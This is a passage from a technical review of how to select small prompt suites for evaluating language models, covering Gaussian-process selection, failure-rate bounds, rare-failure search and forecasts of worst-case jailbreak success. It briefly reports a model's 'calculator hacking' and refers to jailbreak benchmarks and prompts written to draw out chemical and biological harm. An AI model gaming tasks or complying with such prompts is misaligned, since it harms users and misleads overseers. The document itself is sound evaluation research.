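The calculated variance of a design is reliable only if the correlations used to calculate it are reliable. BenchPress takes its scores from papers and model cards, and two thirds of them are missing, so the estimated correlations are unreliable. If those estimates had been exact, the selection by explained variance would have achieved an R² of 0.756, but its actual R² was −0.085. On the complete MMLU table, the expected R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920.

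Entropy gives every benchmark the same value at the first step, so the first choice depends on how ties are broken. In an earlier version of Smola's paper, rounding errors broke the tie, and the paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy when few benchmarks were selected. Yao and colleagues, who followed that version's setup, likewise found that the first MMLU subject chosen by entropy achieved an R² of only about 0.61, compared with 0.86 for facility location. With ties broken by explained variance, entropy also achieves 0.860.

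MMLU subjects range in size from 100 to 1,534 questions. With a budget of 1 percent of all the questions, facility location had an R² of 0.836 when it took subject size into account and 0.373 when it did not, compared with 0.707 for random selection. An evaluator choosing among agent tasks of very different lengths could make the same mistake by ignoring length. When Smola left a whole group of benchmarks out of the selection process, such as one type of text-embedding task, the resulting selections predicted that group no better than a random selection did, so a suite covers only what the evaluator included among the things to predict.

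### Choosing prompts with a Gaussian process

Of these experiments, *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, comes closest to directly testing optimal design on prompts. It treats the target model's score as a Gaussian process over the prompts. At each step, it tests the prompt that most reduces the variance of the estimated average score, and its final estimate is the average of the process's predictions. This is a Bayesian form of c-optimality, and as with other Gaussian designs, an evaluator can pick the whole suite in advance.

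The covariance between two prompts can come from the source models' scores, so that prompts that the same models fail count as similar. It can also come from text embeddings, used either as they are or after further training on past results. The main experiment estimated the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks, testing 1 percent of the prompts in each. Averaging the published errors over the nine benchmarks gives these results, in percentage points:

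| Source of the covariance | Random prompts | Chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Source models' scores | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Text embeddings with further training | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Text embeddings as they are | 9.2 | 10.6 |

A plain average over random prompts had an error of 6.7 points. Four active-testing methods did slightly worse, at 7.1 to 8.1 points.

When the covariance was based on the source models' scores, the Gaussian process removed most of the error even with random prompts, and choosing the prompts removed a good part of the rest. The chosen prompts did better than random ones on seven of the nine benchmarks. When the covariance was based on text embeddings, the chosen prompts did worse than random ones on average, though they did better on about half of the benchmarks. The same selection criterion therefore helped or hurt depending on how well the covariance described the target model's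 behaviour.

These figures are noisy. They concern one target model, and each result for chosen prompts comes from a single suite. The suites are also tiny. One percent of DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations, is three or four prompts.

Huang and colleagues also report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer prompts than other methods to come within one percentage point of the true score, and often needs only one or two. An estimate this accurate after two answers must come almost entirely from the source models. It will be right if the target model resembles them, but an evaluator can't tell from two answers whether it does. The reported count is also the smallest number of prompts that brings the error to one point or less, and an evaluator who doesn't know the true score can't tell when the error is that small.

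To protect against this, the method uses only source models whose past results resemble the target's, and gives no estimate if there are fewer than three such models. In one test, including dissimilar models raised the error by a factor of up to 100.

#### A test at every suite size

In *BayesAME*, Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) set out to show that non-random selection helps, in response to Zhang and colleagues' doubts. Their method also uses a Gaussian process built from source models' scores. One version chooses the prompts that most reduce uncertainty about the average, and another applies the same estimator to random prompts. For the harder test, they used the ten best models as targets and left out the next 20 percent to create a gap between the targets and the sources.

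The table shows two of the benchmarks. The error measure combines all suite sizes up to the full benchmark, so errors can be compared only within a row.

| Benchmark and targets | Random prompts, plain average | Random prompts, BayesAME | Chosen prompts, BayesAME | ProEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, right/wrong scores, similar | 50.4 | 36.4 | 31.7 | 57.8 |
| BBH, right/wrong scores, stronger | 52.6 | 42.0 | 38.4 | 601.0 |
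| MMLU-Pro, probability scores, similar | 27.8 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 82.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, probability scores, stronger | 40.8 | 31.1 | 26.8 | 570.8 |

(A probability score is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which carries more information than right or wrong.)

Across all the benchmarks, replacing the plain average with BayesAME's estimator reduced the error by 10 to 50 percent with random prompts. When BayesAME also chose the prompts, the error fell by a further 1 to 27 percent. But it often selected prompts at random, because it can't distinguish between them when many have exactly the same pattern of scores from the source models. This happened in 7 of the 12 comparisons with right/wrong scores. It would probably also happen with harmful requests that nearly every source model refused, since those prompts would all have the same pattern.

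ProEval's errors here with stronger targets were 5 to 16 times those of a plain average. This doesn't contradict its good results with 1 percent of the prompts, because the error measure gives the most weight to large suites. If a method's error were the same at every size, suites smaller than a tenth of the benchmark would contribute only 1 percent of the total. Cordero Encinar and colleagues explain that ProEval's estimate can stay wrong even for large suites, because it averages the process's predictions instead of using the actual scores of the tested prompts. They ran ProEval without its rule for withholding an estimate when it has too few similar sources. Still, an evaluator of a new and stronger model has reason to worry that more testing may not correct ProEval's estimate.

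### Why the experiments disagree

Zhang and colleagues and Cordero Encinar and colleagues agree more about estimators than about selection. Both found that, with random prompts, an estimator that uses source models' scores and is corrected with the target's answers does better than a plain average, even when the target is stronger than the sources. Both also found that, with right/wrong scores, k-medoids suites with cluster weights did worse than a plain average over random prompts. They differ over whether any selection rule is worth using, and Zhang and colleagues had not tested one that minimises the variance of the estimated average.

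Much of the remaining variation is explained by what information the selection rule uses. Scores from hundreds of similar models show which prompts those models tend to pass or fail together, and selecting prompts on that basis helped in several experiments. Text embeddings worked well in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, where the pool mixed coding problems, mathematics and tool use, and much of the task was to include prompts of each kind. Within MMLU, the evaluator needs to know which questions a model will get wrong, and a question's topic may not predict that well.

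A selected suite must also reduce error enough to justify giving up a valid confidence interval. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so a 10 percent reduction is equivalent to testing about 23 percent more prompts, or about 47 more for a suite of 200. If running the extra prompts takes little time or compute, a larger random sample achieves the same precision and keeps the interval valid. If each prompt is a long agent task, selection may be the better choice, provided that the target model resembles the source models.

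A random sample with the augmented estimator is the safer choice when the evaluator doesn't know whether the source models predict the new model's results well. The sample can be stratified if the pool has useful labels. If the source models predict poorly, the estimate will still be about as precise as a plain average, whereas the regression in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was off by more than 10 points. This matters especially for safety tests, because a new model may misbehave in ways that earlier models did not, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking.

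These experiments mostly use averages over a whole benchmark or a group of prompts to evaluate suites. None of the results above includes the largest error at any single prompt, so they don't show whether a G-optimal suite's worst-case guarantee would hold for a language model.

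## Can a small suite bound the worst case?

The experiments with selected suites measured errors in averages, so they don't show whether 200 tests can limit how badly a model behaves on untested prompts. Without an assumption linking the model's behavior across prompts, the tests can't. If all 200 tested prompts pass, the model may never fail, or it may always fail on one particular untested prompt. That prompt could be any of the untested ones, however the suite was chosen. Even if 9,999 prompts in a pool of 10,000 pass, the model could still fail every time on the last one.

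A small suite can miss rare failures even when its prompts are chosen cleverly. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that misbehaves only on a hidden, random set of inputs. Each input has probability h of belonging to the set, whatever the evaluator has seen so far. An evaluator who runs n tests then has at most an nh chance of hitting the set, even when choosing each test based on earlier answers. If h is 0.1 percent and n is 200, the limit is 20 percent. Random sampling already achieves 18 percent, so no selection rule can do much better.

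The proof assumes the hidden set is unrelated to anything the evaluator knows about the prompts. If real failures share recognisable features, a good search can find them much faster.

### What a clean result does bound

A random sample bounds how often the model fails. If the failure rate over the deployment distribution is p, then n independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound after n passes is the p for which this probability is 5 percent:

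p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 200 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5 percent. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would have 15,000 failures a day. The bound also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Every prompt might have the same small chance of failing, or a fixed 1.5 percent of the traffic might fail every time.

A kind of request that makes up 0.1 percent of traffic has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in the suite. If h is the request's share of traffic, Srivastava's formula shows that ln(1/η)/h tests are enough to include at least one such request with probability 1 − η. About 3,000 tests give a 95 percent chance of including one.

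The gap matters more if the request becomes common after release. Suppose its share grows from 0.1 percent in the test distribution to 10 percent in deployment. Compare a model that never fails with one that fails on every such request and no others. Their deployment failure rates are 0 and 10 percent, but they give identical results on the suite 82 percent of the time. Srivastava's lower bound implies that any method of estimating the failure rate has an expected error of at least 2 percentage points for one of the two models.

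### Bounds for several groups at once

In the four-group example, an evaluator might see no failures in any group. For that case, the table gives the upper bound for a group by itself and the wider bound needed for all four groups' bounds to hold at once with 95 percent confidence. The wider bounds divide the permitted 5 percent error equally among the groups.

| Clean tests in the group | Bound for this group alone | Bound if all four must hold |
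|---|---|---|
| 140 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| 18 | 15.3% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 88.8% |

Proportional allocation gives group D two tests. Group D fails 40 percent of the time, but both tests still pass 36 percent of the time. When they do, the evaluator can conclude only that the group's failure rate is below 78 percent.

An evaluator who only wants to show that no group fails more than 5 percent of the time doesn't need the wider bounds. If some group did fail more often than that, the chance that 59 tests of it would all pass is below 5 percent. So 59 tests per group are enough if they all pass, however many groups there are.

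The correction is necessary if some groups fail and the evaluator reports the others as safe. Among 100 groups that each fail 5 percent of the time, about five would pass all 59 tests by luck. The evaluator needs 149 tests per group to keep the chance of even one such mistake below 5 percent.

Dividing the budget among groups multiplies the number of tests needed by far more than the correction does. A hundred groups need 5,900 tests without the correction and 14,900 with it. In the extreme case, every prompt is its own group, so the suite has to include the whole pool, and showing that none of 10,000 prompts fails more than 5 percent of the time takes 590,000 answers.

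### Searching where failures cluster

Random sampling takes very many runs when failures are rare. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that it takes about ten million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size. Their own method needs far fewer because it learns where the failures are.

The test problems come from templates based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The evaluator can vary the names and numbers in each template, which gives about 100,000 versions. Failures clustered heavily. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b ran with low reasoning effort on one template, 82 percent of its failures occurred when a certain fraction in the question was 2/7.

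The search begins with uniform sampling. After each batch, it raises the probability of sampling the parameter values that appeared in failures, so later batches contain more failures. The evaluator weights each result by the ratio of its probability density under uniform sampling to its density under the search, which recovers the failure rate under uniform sampling. Mixing in some uniform sampling keeps these weights from becoming too large. To reach the same precision, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template and 16 times as many for a Qwen model on another.

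A batch without failures gives the search no information, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures. The method also benefits from a short list of parameters to vary, and open-ended requests have no such list.

A severity score can guide the search for failures before the first one is found. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often random prompts make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They run a batch of prompts, keep those with the most severe answers, generate new prompts near them, and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three successive thresholds, a random prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the last one. This can take as few as 200 runs. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution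 of token sequences generated from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. The method also needs intermediate scores, which a grader that gives only 0 or 1 doesn't provide.

### How misspecification undermines the G-optimal guarantee

Neither kind of search bounds f(x) at a particular untested prompt. A G-optimal suite seems to offer this, since by the equivalence theorem its largest prediction variance is only σ²d/n. But the variance is the whole error only if the linear model is exactly right. Otherwise,

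f(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ + ψ(x),

where ψ(x) is the misspecification. Least squares partly mistakes ψ at the tested prompts for a change in β. As *Jittering and Clustering* (2023) sets out, this shifts the estimate of β by M⁻¹b on average, where b = Σ aᵢφ(xᵢ)ψ(xᵢ). The prediction at x therefore has a bias of

φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹b − ψ(x).

The number of tests, n, does not appear in this expression. Adding tests in the same proportions reduces the variance but leaves the bias unchanged.

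In the earlier example with topic sensitivity x, suppose the failure rate is 25 percent for borderline requests at x = 0 and falls along a curve to 5 percent at x = −1 and x = 1, so f(x) = 0.25 − 0.2x². An evaluator who fits a straight line, using the D- and G-optimal suite for a line, puts half of the tests at each end. Since the failure rate is 5 percent at both ends, the fitted line is flat at about 5 percent. The calculated standard error at x = 0 is 1.5 percentage points with 200 tests and 0.15 points with 20,000, but in both cases the estimate there is about 20 points too low.

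#### Balancing variance and bias

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, analysed this problem of fitting a line to a curve. They looked for the suite that minimises the average squared error over the whole range, counting both variance and bias. For a suite placed symmetrically around zero, let c be the average of x² over the tests. In units of σ²/n, the average squared error is

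1 + 1/(3c) + α²(c² − 2c/3 + 1/5), with α = β₂√n/σ,

where β₂ is the coefficient of x² in the true curve. The part without α is the variance, which favours tests as far apart as possible. The part with α² is the squared bias, which is smallest at c = 1/3, the value for tests spread evenly from −1 to 1. Since α grows with √n, bias matters more as the budget increases.

| Source of the error | Best spread of the tests (√c) |
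|---|---|
| Variance only | As wide as possible |
| Variance four times the squared bias | 0.72 |
| Equal amounts of each | 0.62 |
| Bias only | 0.58 |

Even when variance contributes four times as much as bias, the best suite is close to the one that would be best for bias alone. Box and Draper suggest that a designer who has to ignore one of the two might do better to ignore variance, although most work on design had ignored bias instead.

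In the example, moving the tests from the ends to a spread of 0.58 reduces the root-mean-square bias from 14.6 points to 6.0 and the largest bias from 20 points to 13.3. For an evaluator who cares only about the largest bias, c = 1/2 is the best choice. It reduces that bias to 10 points, the lowest any symmetric suite can achieve with a straight line.

Box and Draper also prove, more generally, that if the fitted polynomial has too low a degree, the average squared bias is smallest when the suite's moments (the averages of x, x² and so on) match those of an even spread over the region. This holds whatever the missing coefficients are. For uneven traffic, the same reasoning favours a suite whose moments match the traffic's. A large random sample of the traffic approximately meets this condition.

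They also wanted a design to reveal a bad fit. A few dozen tests at x = 0 would reveal one here, because about a quarter would fail, but the line predicts only one in twenty.

#### Designs for an unknown misspecification

An evaluator rarely knows that ψ, the missing part of f, is a polynomial. *Model-robust* designs allow for any ψ in a large class and minimise the average squared error for the worst ψ in that class. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (Wiens, 2025) traces this approach to Huber's 1975 designs for fitting straight lines. Nearly uniform designs have less bias but more variance than designs concentrated on a few points, whose bias can be large. Wiens proposes limiting either bias or variance and minimising the other.

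*Jittering and Clustering* cites Wiens's 1992 proof that, over a continuous range of inputs, any design that puts a positive share of its tests on isolated points has an infinite worst-case error. The error is infinite because the class limits only the average size of ψ, so ψ can be arbitrarily large at exactly the tested points without raising the average. With a finite pool of prompts, the worst-case error is finite. *A Note on Minimax Robustness of Designs Against Correlated or Heteroscedastic Responses* (2023) describes robust designs for finite sets of possible tests and shows that they remain worst-case optimal when the noise is unequal or correlated, within a set limit.

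Limiting the average misspecification only weakly limits the worst case. If the root-mean-square of ψ over a pool of 10,000 prompts is 2 percentage points, four of those prompts could be off by 100 points each. Model-robust designs protect the average prediction against an unfavourable ψ, but the prediction for a single prompt can still be badly wrong.

### A bound on the error at every prompt

A guarantee for each prompt requires a bound on ψ at each prompt. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) proves what guarantees such a bound allows. It studies a learner looking for the action with the highest reward, but the mathematics is the same if prompts replace actions and failure rates replace rewards.

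Suppose that |ψ(x)| is at most ε at every prompt in the pool. Then some suite with at most 4d ln(ln d) + 16 distinct prompts has the following property. If the evaluator knows f exactly at those prompts and fits the linear model with the design's weights, every prediction in the pool is within

ε(1 + √(2d))

of the true failure rate. The bound is the same for a pool of any size.

The proof starts from a design whose largest v(x) is at most 2d. This is twice the optimal value, but the design needs far fewer prompts than an exactly optimal one may need when d is large. Misspecification at the tested prompts shifts the prediction at x by

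Σ aᵢ ψ(xᵢ) φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(xᵢ).

1. Since no |ψ(xᵢ)| exceeds ε, the shift is at most ε times the weighted average of |φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(xᵢ)|.
2. An average of absolute values is never larger than the root-mean-square of the same values.
3. The mean square here is φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹MM⁻¹φ(x), which is v(x). The shift is therefore at most ε√v(x), and so at most ε√(2d).
4. The true f(x) can differ from its own linear part by another ε, which gives the total.

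So v(x) limits the bias as well as the variance, and G-optimality is still a sensible criterion when the linear model is slightly wrong. For an exactly G-optimal suite, the same proof gives a bound of ε(1 + √d), but that suite may need up to d(d + 1)/2 prompts.

If 50 features represent f to within 2 percentage points everywhere, the bound is 0.02 × (1 + √100), or 22 points. The exactly optimal suite lowers it to 16 points but may need 1,275 prompts. The table shows how the bound for the smaller suite changes with the number of features and the size of the misspecification.

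| Features (d) | Limit on distinct prompts (approximate) | Bound, ε = 1 point | ε = 2 points | ε = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 27 |
| 50 | 289 | 11 | 22 | 55 |
| 768 | 5,833 | 40 | 80 | Over 100 |

These figures leave out noise, which adds a standard error of up to 0.5 × √(2d/n) at the worst prompt for d features and n independent answers scored 0 or 1. With 50 features, reducing that to 5 points can take 10,000 answers. With ten features, ε = 2 points and 200 answers, the standard error can be 16 points and the bias 11. A 95 percent interval for the failure rate at one prompt, allowing for both, could then extend about 42 points on either side of the estimate. The noise is lower if failures are rare, but the evaluator can't assume they are rare at the worst prompt.

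#### Where the limit on misspecification comes from

The theorem assumes that ε is known, and the suite can't establish its value. Extra test prompts can show how well the features fit on average, but ε is the largest misfit across the pool, including prompts that nobody has run.

The model's largest error in predicting a prompt's failure rate, ε, may be very large. If two prompts have the same features but one fails 1 percent of the time and the other 90 percent, no single prediction can be within 44 points of both. The bound then exceeds 100 points for any number of features. Almost the same problem arises when a jailbreak phrase sharply raises a prompt's failure rate but barely changes its embedding, unless the prediction model's coefficients are huge. With group labels as features, the smallest possible ε is half the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates in the most varied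 group. If a group contains some prompts that always fail and others that never do, that is 50 points.

#### Accurate features that don't help

The factor of √d does not come only from using least squares. Du, Kakade and colleagues found a construction in which accurate features are useless (*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, 2019), and Lattimore and colleagues adapted it to this setting.

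In a space with many dimensions, a huge number of vectors can all be nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose each prompt in the pool has one of these vectors as its features, and a single unknown prompt always fails while the others never do. If β equals the failing prompt's vector, the linear model predicts 1 at that prompt and almost 0 everywhere else. The features can therefore represent f accurately whichever prompt fails. Because this is equally true of every prompt, the features don't help the evaluator find the failing one, which takes testing about half of the pool on average.

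Let δ be any error larger than ε. For some features and a large enough pool, finding a prompt whose failure rate is within δ of the highest takes an average of at least

½ exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

tests. With 768 features and δ = 2ε, this is more than ten billion. With 50 features it is only about two, so the lower bound hardly matters at that size. It matches the earlier theorem in showing that an error proportional to ε√d is roughly the best that a small suite can guarantee for all feature maps, but the constants are far apart.

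*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) explains when features can be this uninformative. To hide one always-failing prompt among N, the construction needs ε√d to be at least √(8 ln N), which is 8.6 for a pool of 10,000. With ε = 0.02 and d = 50 features, ε√d is only 0.14. Fifty features therefore could not fit every possible location of the failing prompt to within 0.02, so a fit that close would mean the features carry information about f.

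The penalty also disappears if the evaluator only needs to bound the average error. Lattimore and colleagues note that when the tested prompts are a random sample from P, the average squared prediction error over P is of order d/n + ε² under mild conditions, so the misspecification term ε² is not multiplied by d. A representative suite can therefore give good predictions for typical traffic even if the features allow large errors at a few prompts.

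### Forecasting the worst prompt in deployment

An accurate linear model would be one way to find the highest failure rate. Jones and colleagues forecast it without linking individual prompts, by extrapolating from the worst prompts in a random sample:

1. Draw m prompts from the deployment distribution and measure f(x) for each.
2. Convert each value to a score, z = −ln(−ln f(x)), which spreads out very small probabilities.
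3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score at that point back into a failure rate.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three types. The line is correct for the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue informally for expecting that type here.

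In a hypothetical example, the worst 1 percent of prompts each fail at least once in a million answers, and the worst 0.1 percent each fail at least once in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln f by two thirds, where f is the highest failure rate among those queries. The forecast for f is 0.2 percent among 10,000 queries and 1.7 percent among 100,000.

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful information. Evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to forecast the maximum over 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72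 percent of the time.

The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent missed by an average factor of more than 2,000. Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from a factor of about 105 to about 22.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without sampling any answers. Measuring how often a model gives harmful information in any wording takes many answers per prompt. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest failure rate would exceed 50 percent. At 100 answers each, even a set of 100 evaluation prompts requires 10,000 answers. *Estimating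 Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a more efficient way to measure small failure rates, using a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Building that version requires access to the model's weights.

#### What the forecast assumes

The method could help with behaviours too rare for the deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues to measure, but only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. Users who adapt their attacks to the model would violate this assumption. The prompts must also be a random sample, because the method uses a prompt's rank to estimate how rare it is. If an optimiser chose the suite for variety or extreme features, the ten highest scores would no longer correspond to known shares of traffic.

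The extrapolation also works only if the ten highest scores come from the part of the distribution that determines the maximum. If 0.1 percent of traffic behaves differently from the rest, a sample of 200 will usually contain none of it, so the line will be fitted only to ordinary prompts and nothing in the sample will reveal the problem. The forecasts have no error bars. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but a deployment with billions of queries may require six or more.

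*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model so that forecasts of this kind become more accurate.

### The worst prompt in a fixed set

An evaluator may want to know the highest failure rate among a short list of critical prompts. Running each prompt once can't measure this, because a single failure makes the highest observed failure rate 100%.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, run each prompt several times and use a *Beta distribution* to describe the uncertainty about its pass rate. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the prompt passes r of k runs, the updated distribution is Beta(a + r, b + k − r). To estimate the worst pass rate, they draw one value for every prompt from its updated distribution, record the smallest, and repeat this 10,000 times.

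One test of this method used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, with the model instructed to begin its answers by agreeing. With probability 0.9, there was at least one request that the model refused less than 2 percent of the time. The results were more encouraging for GPT-5.4 mini on 15 simulated household tasks. The model failed four of them in a single run at temperature zero, but with probability 0.9, it would succeed at even the hardest task on at least 3 percent of attempts at the normal temperature.

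Kher and colleagues also choose which prompt to run next based on the answers so far, but they estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above some threshold rather than look for the worst prompt. Their method picks the prompt whose next answer should most reduce the variance of that count. On two agent benchmarks it needed 43 to 44 percent fewer answers than running every prompt equally often. On JailbreakBench it saved 54 to 84 percent with thresholds of 80 percent or lower, but almost nothing with a threshold of 95 percent, because it kept rerunning prompts that the model nearly always refused, in order to confirm that they were above the threshold.

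With only a few runs per prompt, the estimate of the worst pass rate depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a model passes every run on 100 prompts, and all pass rates are equally likely under the prior. The median estimate of the worst pass rate is 19 percent after two runs per prompt, 64 percent after ten, and 91 percent after fifty. The early estimates are low because each prompt could still have a low pass rate. The method treats these chances as independent, so at least one low rate among 100 prompts is likely.

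Independence also means that testing some prompts doesn't change the prior for the others. If the evaluator tested 200 prompts from a pool of 10,000, the estimated worst pass rate would be very close to zero because of the 9,800 untested prompts, whatever the model had answered. Kher and colleagues mention that a Gaussian process over text embeddings could link the prompts. The estimate for an untested prompt would then depend on which prompts have similar embeddings.

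## How does the choice of features change what counts as covered?

Linking prompts through their text embeddings works only if prompts with similar embeddings fail at similar rates. Strata, covering radii and information matrices also depend on the features, so the same suite can cover the pool under one feature map φ and leave a large gap under another.

### Covering topics but not tools

Suppose a pool has 10,000 prompts, 500 in each of 20 topics. In every topic, 450 prompts are short chats, on which the model fails 1 percent of the time. The other 50 are long conversations with tools available, on which it fails 21 percent of the time. The overall failure rate is 3 percent.

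An evaluator who describes prompts only by topic tests the ten most typical prompts in each one, all of them short chats. Measured by topic, this suite of 200 is perfect:

- Every pool prompt has the same features as some tested prompt, so the covering radius is zero.
- The topic shares match the pool's, so the maximum mean discrepancy is zero.
- The normalised variance v(x) is 20 at every prompt. That equals the number of features, so the suite is D- and G-optimal.

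But the expected estimate is 1 percent, a third of the true rate. Suppose the evaluator adds a 21st feature that is 1 if the model has tools and 0 if not. No tested prompt has tools, so the information matrix no longer has an inverse, and the 200 scores contain no information about the effect of tools.

Drawing the ten prompts at random within each topic removes the bias, because about 20 of the 200 prompts will be tool conversations. But the standard error is 1.21 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample, because every topic has the same failure rate. Stratifying by tool access instead lowers the standard error to 1.13 points with proportional allocation and to 0.92 points with Neyman allocation, which assigns 63 of the 200 prompts to tool conversations.

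Real misbehaviour can depend on tools in this way. A model can't engage in calculator hacking without a web browser, whatever the topic.

### What each kind of feature requires

| Features | What the evaluator needs | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and metadata, such as topic, length and tools | Records, or a classifier to add labels | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Text embeddings | The text of each prompt | Small changes in wording that change behaviour, and settings outside the text |
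| Past models' responses | Scores for many models on every prompt | Behaviour that is new in the target model |
| Rated demands | A rating scale and a model to apply it | Properties that the scale leaves out |
| Reasoning traces | A worked answer to every prompt from some model | Differences that don't appear in that model's reasoning |
| Internal activations | Access to a model's weights, and a run over the pool | Which activations lead to failure |

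Metadata is easy to collect and would have solved the problem in the example, but only if the evaluator had thought to record tool access. Embeddings don't require anyone to name the relevant properties in advance, but they may handle long conversations badly. For instance, Yao and colleagues cut each text off at 8,192 tokens, so an embedding made that way would leave out part of a longer agent session.

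### Similar text and similar behaviour

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) tests whether models perform similarly on prompts with similar meanings. Performance was correlated across prompts, but similarity of meaning significantly explained the correlation on only one benchmark, the news-summary set CNN/Daily Mail. There, models' performance was highly correlated across prompts about the economy or global warming. The relationship was also significant in an analysis that compared the reasons attached to prompts, such as the model's inability to do the mathematics.

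*CoT-Core* builds its features from each question and a language model's step-by-step reasoning about it, even when the model's answer is wrong. An embedding model converts the question and reasoning together into a vector. The method then clusters these vectors and selects the question nearest each cluster's centre for the evaluation.

Adding the reasoning to the question text changes which questions count as neighbours. Two physics problems, one about a bubble chamber and the other about a spherical detector, were 0.546 apart by question text but 0.213 apart with the reasoning, because both require the same calculation of relativistic time dilation. Two questions about a spotted star moved from 0.196 to 0.389 apart, because they share vocabulary but need different physics. If a suite tests only one question from a pair, the choice of features might therefore determine whether the second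 question counts as covered.

The table gives the average error in percentage points with 10 percent of each benchmark's questions, using plain or cluster-weighted averages.

| Benchmark | Random | Clusters of question text | Clusters of text and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.46 | 2.41 | 2.09 |
| MMLU | 1.02 | 1.54 | 0.81 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.93 | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 7.97 | 8.59 | 7.31 |

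Reasoning helped on all four benchmarks at this size. But with 15 percent of the questions, random choice was slightly better on every benchmark except GPQA, so the advantage is not dependable.

The details of the features matter too. On GPQA, removing false starts and repetition from the reasoning lowered the error from 7.31 to 6.66 points. Replacing all numbers and objects with abstract descriptions raised it to 8.31, worse than choosing questions at random. The size of the model that wrote the reasoning mattered less. With 20 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions, the error was 0.57 points when a model with 1 billion parameters wrote the reasoning and 0.65 when a model with 72 billion did, a difference well within the noise.

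In a safety evaluation, the relevant reasoning may be about whether to comply with a request, and the model that writes the traces may reason about that quite differently from the target model.

### Past models' responses

Response patterns come closest to what the evaluator wants to predict, since they put prompts together if the same models pass or fail them. But with few source models, they are unreliable. Yao and colleagues compared text embeddings with features that a neural network had learned from models' scores, in a version of item response theory. They changed only the features and kept the selection rule the same. These are the overall errors with 80 prompts, as fractions of the true score:

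| Selection rule | Text embeddings | Response features |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 0.050 | 0.141 |
| k-center | 0.139 | 0.112 |
| Clustering | 0.080 | 0.118 |

A random suite had an error of 0.084, so facility location went from clearly better than random to clearly worse when the features changed. With k-center, the response features did better, although that gap is within the noise. The results also depend on what the evaluator is estimating. With both k-center and clustering at 80 prompts, response features gave smaller errors than text features for scores in the five capabilities. With facility location and 200 prompts, the errors were about equal, at 0.107 for response features and 0.113 for text features.

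Yao and colleagues attribute the poor results to instability. They had only 18 models, divided into three groups of six. In each round, two groups were available for learning the features and the third was used for testing. Within a benchmark, the rank correlation between two rounds' prompt similarities ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, and it was below 0.7 for many benchmarks. Any two rounds share six of their twelve source models, so the correlation might be even lower for features learned from entirely separate models.

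Text embeddings do not have this problem, because they stay the same whichever models are available, but this doesn't make them relevant to behaviour. The embedded text in this experiment also included reference answers, grading tests or expected actions. A user's request usually comes with none of these, so an evaluator who embeds deployment prompts would have less information.

With hundreds of source models, response features can do much better, as the ProEval and BayesAME experiments showed.

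### Rating what a prompt demands

*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, so it needs no source models. The method compresses the ratings to three dimensions, clusters the questions and tests the model on one from each cluster. Its final estimate combines the cluster-weighted average with a prediction of how the model's success falls as each demand rises.

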